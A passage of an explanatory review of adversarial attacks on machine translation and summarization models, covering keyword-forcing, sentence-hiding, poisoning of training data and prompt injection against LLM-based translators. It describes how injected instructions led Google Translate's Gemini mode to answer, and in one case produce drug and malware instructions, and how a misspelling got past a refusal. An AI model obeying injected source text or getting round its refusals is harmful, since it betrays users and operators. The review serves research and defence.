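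Their averages suggest another reason. With references, the attack found no useful edit for 35% of sentences and left them unchanged, while without references it changed nearly every sentence. By a rough calculation from the published scores, the edits made without references reduced the source's similarity to the original by about 7% and other systems' translation quality by about 5%, compared with about 3% for both when references were used. So the edits made without references did more harm to other systems, but they usually failed the test because they reduced the source's similarity even more than the translation quality.

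Edits chosen without reference translations reduced translation quality by about 16% on the system used to build the attack, but only about a third as much on another system. Merkhofer and colleagues found no rule for predicting which pairs of systems attacks would transfer between. Even attacks built on the multilingual model did not transfer better between its own output languages.

An ensemble attack picks the paraphrase that does the most damage on average across several systems, which favours edits that exploit a shared weakness over those that exploit one system's quirks. Without references, attacks built on seven systems did slightly more damage to the eighth than attacks built on one, and changed the source slightly less. That was enough to pass on half the systems, but only narrowly, with a highest score of 1.02. Attacks on the system they were built on scored 1.04 to 1.20.

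Copying a service and averaging over several systems both give the attacker a better stand-in for the system they can't inspect. But neither study shows reliable control over the output. Wallace and colleagues forced a chosen word in at most a fifth of sentences, and Merkhofer and colleagues didn't try to choose the output.

The attack's paraphrases could still cause strange errors. When it added a stray possessive ending to a sentence about readers criticizing *The Times*, one German system wrote that The Times is an American actress, though its translation of the original sentence was already poor. After another edit, a system translated a sentence about Prince Harry detonating a mine in Angola as saying that he himself had detonated there.

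### Damage is easier to cause than a chosen word

Attacks that only aim to lower quality have much higher reported transfer rates than the targeted flips. TransFool can compute gradients on one model and query the target only to check whether the translation's BLEU score has halved. With 23 to 36 queries per sentence, it succeeded against mBART50 for 63% to 70% of sentences. When the two models translated into different languages, it still succeeded for 61% to 66%.

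Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, also report strong transfer to Baidu's and Bing's online translators. Against mBART50, their attack needed more than 1,200 queries per sentence and succeeded less often than TransFool. *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023) describes its attack as only "moderately transferable" and reports that the most damaging examples transferred best. Unlike Merkhofer and colleagues' test, none of these success rates subtracts the change to the source, so they probably overstate how often the systems made real errors.

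An attacker can also search on the service itself instead of using a stand-in. Chertkov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2023), in *Translate your gibberish*, looked for seven-letter strings that aren't Russian words but that a service still translates into English words. They used a language model to score how natural the input and output looked, and allowed 1,000 translations per service. The search found such strings for DeepL, Google and Yandex. Google translated one as "Knight" and another as "Gagarin".

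The search rewarded any natural-looking English, so Chertkov and colleagues could not choose which words it produced. Google translated at least 11 of its 33 best strings as "Kommersant", the name of a Russian newspaper. The researchers could then select from the results and combine them by hand into correct English sentences. This gave them some control over the output, but the vocabulary was tiny and the input was entirely gibberish.

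### The services have changed since

Wallace and colleagues checked their examples on the real services in April 2020 and reported the weaknesses to all three companies. Chertkov and colleagues got most of their Google results from an older version of the translator and warned that readers could not fully reproduce them in a current browser.

All three services from the 2020 study now use large language models in some form. Google says its translator uses Gemini models between English and nearly 20 languages, including German. It began introducing them in the United States and India on December 12, 2025, according to Slator's *Google Translate Gets Major Gemini Boost*. Microsoft's *Azure Translator API Version 2026‑06‑06 (GA)* (2026) lets developers choose between a conventional translation model and a language model. ChapsVision, which owns Systran, advertises language models alongside its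 own neural engine in *Secure AI Translation*. The transfer rates of 12% to 23% come from older systems, so we can't infer from them how often the same attacks would work today.

The change may also have given attackers a method that needs neither gradients nor a copy of the model. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reports that in February 2026, users got Google Translate's new Advanced mode to answer questions in the source text instead of translating them. Switching back to the Classic mode stopped this. Some readers of *prompt injection in google translate reveals base model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tried to reproduce the behavior and couldn't.

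## Whether the findings hold for transformers and large language models

Most of the 2018 success rates came from attacks on LSTMs, which transformers have since replaced. Cheng and colleagues also tried Seq2Sick on a transformer that takes pieces of words as input, but they describe the result in only two sentences. With one target keyword, the attack's success rate was 17% lower than before, or about 83%, and its BLEU score was 0.13 lower. They conclude that transformers are more robust.

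The paper doesn't report which texts were attacked, the model's size or its training data. If the BLEU score compares the altered source with the original, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the attack also had to change more of the text.

The architecture may not explain the whole drop, because the tokens changed too. Seq2Sick's loss treats a keyword as one entry in the output vocabulary. If a model splits *verhaftet* (arrests) into *verhaft* and *et*, the two pieces must appear next to each other and in the right order, but the loss for several keywords doesn't require either. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether they adapted the loss or used only keywords that the model doesn't split.

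Later results also suggest that transformers are slightly harder to attack. On the Marian transformers, Seq2Sick placed a single keyword in 62% to 87% of translations, except for *krieg*, which was an outlier. Wu and colleagues' TWGA removed a word's translation from their transformer's output about ten percentage points less often than from their LSTM's.

### Summarizers with more training

Later summarizers also differ in training from the one Seq2Sick attacked, which learned mainly from news sentences and their headlines. BART, T5 and Pegasus are transformers that their developers first trained on large collections of general text and then fine-tuned on example summaries.

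The attack closest to Seq2Sick in method is SummAttacker, which Chen, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Robustness of Summarization Systems with Dual Augmentation*, used against BART. It finds the source token that gets the highest attention score at any step of the decoding and attacks the word that contains it, unless that word names a person or place. A language model then proposes replacements that fit the sentence, and the attack discards antonyms and very common words. From the remaining candidates $V_K$, it picks

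$$w' = \arg\max_{w \in V_K} \cos\big(e(w) - e(w_i),\; -g\big)$$

where $e(w)$ is the embedding of word $w$, $w_i$ is the original word, and $g$ is the gradient of the reference summary's log probability. The direction $-g$ is the one in which the reference summary becomes less probable most quickly.

This resembles the HotFlip estimate, but it uses only the direction of the change, not its size. Suppose $-g$ is (1, 0) and two candidates would move the embedding by (0.2, 0) and (3, 1). Their cosines with $-g$ are 1 and 0.95, so SummAttacker picks the first, although the second would do 15 times as much damage by the gradient estimate. The rule may result in less damage but keep the replacement closer to the original word.

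Chen and colleagues report that BART's summaries became much worse when the attack changed one word in each Gigaword text or 5% of the tokens in longer news articles. The edits were fairly mild, lowering ratings of the texts' meaning from 4.4 to 4.1 for Gigaword and to 4.0 for the longer articles.

In one example, the source text describes President Obama imploring voters to support "his government's" economic policies. The attack changed "government" to "party", and the new headline had Obama urging voters to back the economic policies of the "gop", the rival Republican Party. The error is fluent and politically damaging, and nothing in the altered text supports it.

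Chen and colleagues found that "gop" occurs together with "party" six times as often as with "government". Cheng and colleagues had noticed the same kind of association in the LSTM that wrote "arrest" into stories about detectives, so transformers seem to share this weakness. But SummAttacker is designed only to make the reference summary less probable, not to produce "gop" or any other chosen word. Nobody seems to have tested how often an attacker could use such associations to make BART produce a chosen word.

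Li and Liu (2023), in *Summarization Attack via Paraphrasing*, also tried only to degrade summaries. They deleted each sentence of an article in turn to see how much the summary depended on it, then paraphrased the most important fifth of the sentences, up to five. Paraphrasing lowered Pegasus's score on ROUGE, a measure of word overlap commonly used for summaries, by 18.4 points, while deleting the same sentences lowered it by 17.8.

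Rewording a sentence surprisingly does more harm than removing it, but ROUGE may exaggerate the damage. A summary that faithfully follows a reworded article may use the new words and lose points for not matching the original reference summary. Li and Liu also took their 1,000 articles from the dataset's training portion. If Pegasus had already seen those articles with their reference summaries, its scores before the attack would have been unusually high, which left more room for them to drop.

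### Keeping a sentence out of a summary

*Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2024) gave the attacker the more specific goal of keeping the opening sentences of a news collection out of its summary. Summarizers rely heavily on the start of a text because news articles put the important facts there. Someone spreading a false story might exploit this reliance to keep the story out of the summaries that fact-checkers read.

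The attack needs no gradients. It edits the opening sentences of the first article, or moves them, and Thota and Nilizadeh then check whether they still contribute to the summary. BART-Large originally included them 87.4% of the time. When the attack paraphrased the sentences, moved one to the end, or replaced letters with lookalikes from other alphabets, that fell to between 11.6% and 20.2%. (The paper's text and its table disagree about which of these edits gave which figure.)

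They ran the same edits on three chatbots. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the opening sentences still made it into the summary:

| Edit | BART-Large | GPT-3.5 | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4 | 92.7 | 91.5 | 94.9 |
| Deleting characters | 17.4 | 92.1 | 91.5 | 92.9 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 36.2 | 87.3 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| Writing words in lookalike letters | 16.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 | 32.9 |
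| Moving the first article to the end | 10.9 | 21.7 | 19.0 | 11.9 |

Synonyms and missing letters hardly affected what the chatbots included. The chatbots did much worse with lookalike letters, probably because the tokenizer splits a word with foreign characters into unfamiliar pieces, even though a reader sees no difference.

Moving the first article to the end had the largest effect on every model, but this effect is the weakest evidence of an error, because all the text is still there and a summary has to leave something out. The result does show that an attacker who controls the order of the material can influence which parts appear in the summary a reader sees.

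In all these edits, as in a word-removal attack, the attacker chooses what disappears from the summary but not what replaces it. Thota and Nilizadeh did change the tone of summaries in a chosen direction, but they tampered with the training data instead of the source text, replacing reference summaries with versions that reversed the sentiment. When 30% of the training examples had been altered this way, all three fine-tuned models often reversed the sentiment of their own summaries.

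### Hiding a sentence from a translation

An attacker can also make a translator omit a whole sentence. Wallace and colleagues did this to Bing's translator in 2020 with a conspicuous nonsense phrase. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and colleagues (2024), in *NMT-Obfuscator Attack*, did it by placing just one ordinary-looking word between a harmless sentence and the one they wanted to hide.

This white-box attack works much like the keyword attacks. It starts with a random token between the two sentences. At each iteration, it moves that token's embedding in the direction that makes the translation of the harmless sentence alone more probable. It finds the 20 real tokens closest to the new embedding and keeps the one that GPT-2 scores as most natural there. The attack succeeds if the new translation is within five token edits of the original, and it stops after 100 iterations if it has not succeeded.

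Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked two Marian models and the multilingual mBART50, using 3,003 news sentences for each language:

| Hidden sentence | Marian, French | Marian, German | mBART50, French |
|---|---|---|---|
| it's all fake | 92% | 70% | 78% |
| I planted the bomb | 94% | 71% | 78% |
| the revolution will begin at 6pm | 81% | 50% | 76% |
| the secret code is HX532 | 53% | 45% | 64% |
| the password is 1234, please do not share it with anyone | 58% | 14% | 58% |
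| Average | 76% | 50% | 71% |

The rule for success is too loose for the shortest sentences. "It's all fake" is *tout est faux* in French, so a model could translate it in full and still stay within five edits of the original translation. This can't have happened often, though, because adding four words to a 27-word translation would lower its BLEU score against the original to about 0.86, and the average score for "It's all fake" was 0.96. The password sentence is too long for this problem to arise, so its lower rates are the most trustworthy in the table.

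A version of Wallace and colleagues' attack, adapted to search for a separate token for each pair of sentences, succeeded about as often as NMT-Obfuscator, with averages of 75%, 52% and 71%. But its texts had an average perplexity of 162 to 194, compared with 93 to 105 for NMT-Obfuscator. Requiring a natural-looking word therefore made almost no difference to how often the attack succeeded.

In one example, the added word was "Although", and the French translation stopped before the sentence about the password. The English source still contains the complete message, so the translation is clearly wrong. These omissions are better evidence of a model error than most of the keyword successes, in which the attack may have changed the source's meaning. The attacker also knows exactly what the output will be, but only because it is a correct translation of the first sentence.

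### Instructions in place of gradients

All the attacks on translators so far exploit models that only translate. A large language model translates when someone instructs it to, for example by asking it to translate the following text into German. The model receives the instruction and the source text as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next token from all of them.

An attacker can write a request in ordinary language into the source text, and a large language model may carry it out instead of translating it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is much simpler than a keyword attack, in which the attacker has to search for source words that raise the target word's logit. Prompt injection needs no gradients or copy of the model, and a person can do it by hand.

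Prompt injection also mostly avoids the problem of invalid successes. The correct translation of an instruction is the same instruction in another language, so a model that follows it instead of translating it has made a mistake. However, the edit is easy to see because the attacker adds at least a sentence to the source, whereas Seq2Sick often replaced only two words.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested whether models would answer a question instead of translating it if the input told them to. They put this instruction before each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, which tests whether language models give true answers. They translated the questions into other languages with mBART50, because a model trained only to translate has no tendency to answer.

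BLEU was a poor measure of success here. In one of their examples, a good translation of a question about banned films scored 23, while an answer to the question scored 39 because it repeated more of the reference's words. They therefore counted the outputs that ended in a question mark. The table shows the averages for six families of models, including GPT-3 and Llama 2:

| Other language | Into English, no attack | Into English, attack | From English, no attack | From English, attack |
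|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 90% | 63% | 73% | 49% |
| French | 93% | 73% | 74% | 55% |
| Romanian | 91% | 66% | 75% | 55% |
| Russian | 90% | 76% | 71% | 51% |

One fixed sentence, with no search for a better one, reduced the share of outputs that looked like translations by about 21 percentage points on average. Some of these failures came from T5 models that produced only blank space rather than following the sentence. The measure can also miss failures, since some Llama 2 models passed by just repeating the English question.

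Sun and Miceli-Barone conclude that models are more easily distracted by English, the language they know best. The rates are lower for English sources, but they were already lower before the attack, which reduced them by almost the same number of points in both directions. The averages also cover different models, because T5 and its variant FLAN-T5 translated only from English.

Larger models were not reliably safer. When GPT-3 and InstructGPT translated from English into German or French under attack, the second or third of four sizes did best and the largest did much worse, possibly because a model has to be fairly capable to follow the attacker's instruction at all. But two later models of the same size as the largest reversed the decline, and a single example translation in the prompt prevented it in Llama 2.

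### A test of competing translation systems

Miceli-Barone and Sun (2024), in *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation*, ran a similar attack on all the systems participating in WMT 2024, an annual translation competition. They compared general-purpose language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3 with language models specially trained to translate, anonymous commercial online services, and other systems that mostly used older designs.

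They tested five kinds of attack. The simplest is a direct instruction like the one in the earlier study. A more elaborate one, which they call a task switch, includes a finished translation followed by a new task, so that the model may conclude that its translation work is over. A language model judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else:

| Type of system | Translations, no attack | Translations, direct instruction | Answers, no attack | Answers, direct instruction | Answers, task switch |
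|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language models | 92% | 48% | 6% | 46% | 39% |
| Language models trained to translate | 93% | 65% | 6% | 26% | 31% |
| Online services | 91% | 76% | 7% | 14% | 32% |
| Other systems | 62% | 40% | 6% | 22% | 30% |

When given a direct instruction, general-purpose models answered almost half of the questions. Training a language model specifically to translate considerably reduced that share, and the online services were the most resistant.

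The 46% for general-purpose models is probably somewhat too high, because the judge makes mistakes, as Miceli-Barone and Sun acknowledge. It classified 6% or 7% of outputs as answers even when the source contained no instruction to answer. Under attack, it classified 22% to 30% of the "other" group's outputs as answers, although many of those systems had only learned to translate and should not be able to follow instructions. The group also includes systems of unknown design, some of which may be language models, but part of the figure is probably misclassification. Still, the gap between the general-purpose models and the online services is too large to dismiss.

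More complicated attacks did not always produce more answers. When Miceli-Barone and Sun wrote the task switch in JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data, the share of answers fell to 13% for general-purpose models and 6% for online services. The JSON made some systems produce text that was neither an answer nor a translation.

The test also casts doubt on the idea that English instructions are especially distracting. For translation from Czech into Ukrainian and from Japanese into Chinese, it used versions of the attack in both the source language and English. With the direct instruction, general-purpose models answered 23 percentage points less often when the attack was in English, while the online services answered 17 points more often.

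### What happened to Google Translate

The resistance of the online services in 2024 may not have lasted. By February 2026, Google Translate's Advanced mode sometimes answered questions instead of translating them.

The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words* attributes the problem directly to the switch to Gemini in late 2025. That fits the WMT results, in which general-purpose language models were the most likely to follow an instruction in the source, and the observation that the Classic mode was unaffected. The problem seemed to occur only with certain languages. Google had not commented when Android Authority reported it on February 9.

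Most of the published examples are harmless questions, but according to The Decoder, one user got the translator to write instructions for making drugs and malware. The user chose the subject of the whole output, and the system wrote fluent text about it instead of a translation. No keyword attack gave nearly this much control over the output.

This evidence comes from informal tests by individual users, and not everyone could reproduce the behaviour. It shows that such control was possible, but not how often it would succeed across different requests and languages. The WMT test doesn't measure this either, because it counts any answer as a success, whatever its content. To get one exact sentence, an attacker would have to ask for it and the model would have to produce it word for word, which neither of the two translation studies tried.

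Developers can try to separate the task from the source text more clearly. *BASIS* (2026), a paper on defences against prompt injection, uses translation into Chinese as a test task and sets out several levels of protection. One puts the source text between tags, another repeats the task after the source, and the most explicit tells the model to translate everything between the tags and ignore any commands there. These defences are also text in the prompt, so they don't guarantee that the model will follow them instead of commands in the source.

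### Tests of chosen outputs since 2025

Prompt injection doesn't show whether the original kind of attack, a small change that forces a chosen word, still works on the language models that translate today. Two recent papers on attacks against language models don't test this either.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs*, call part of their method a targeted attack, but its target is a category of text rather than a chosen word. The attack groups a model's answers into broad classes, trains a small classifier to imitate them, and pushes each text towards the class furthest from its meaning. They also apply the attack to translation, where they measure only how far it lowers BLEU and a similar score.

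*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained an attacker by rewarding it for edits that mislead a model. The attacker was tested on question answering and on judging whether one sentence follows from another, but not on translation or summarization. In one example, misspelling one word made Llama 3 8B comply with a harmful request that it had refused. Small edits can therefore still change a newer model's behavior, but in that example the attacker controlled only whether the model answered, not which words it used.

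There seems to be no published test from 2025 or 2026 in which a small edit to a source text forces a current language model to include a chosen keyword in its translation. The success rates of Seq2Sick and its successors come from models built only to translate or summarize, most of them far smaller than today's. It is unknown whether those rates would be higher or lower on a current model.

Speech translation is the exception. In *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) added noise to recordings so that the translation became a complete message of their choice, rather than just containing a chosen word. They attacked Canary and several versions of Seamless, two families of speech translation models, with full access to the weights.

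The method follows the gradient of the target message's log-loss. To compute it, the attack gives the decoder the correct earlier words of the message at each step, so an early mistake doesn't affect the later words. Because a recording can change by tiny amounts, the attack never has to round its changes to real words.

Liu and colleagues tested five target messages, all short rebukes such as "Are you insane?", with 12 recordings in six languages. With the middle of three noise limits, the English output of the largest standard Seamless model matched the target for 52 of the 60 combinations. They counted an output as a match if it was at least as close in meaning to the target as the most distant of six paraphrases written by ChatGPT.

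The attack also carried over between output languages. Noise built to produce the message in English produced it in French in 30 of 60 cases and in Mandarin in 19. Noise built for English, Mandarin, German and French together also worked in Italian in 53 cases and in Spanish in 55. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the model representing meaning in largely the same way for every language.

Another version of the attack generated music that the model translated as the target message, succeeding in 6 to 10 of 10 attempts, depending on the output language. Music has no meaning to translate, so these successes cannot be correct translations of the altered source.

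These results support the earlier conclusion that much of text models' protection comes from their discrete input. But the noise was probably perceptible at the levels that worked best, although Liu and colleagues call it imperceptible. On PESQ, a measure of speech quality that runs from about 1 to 4.5, the recordings from the 52 successful attacks scored about 1.4, no better than recordings with random noise of the same strength. With the strictest limit on the noise, the score rose to about 2.4 and the number of successes fell to 32.
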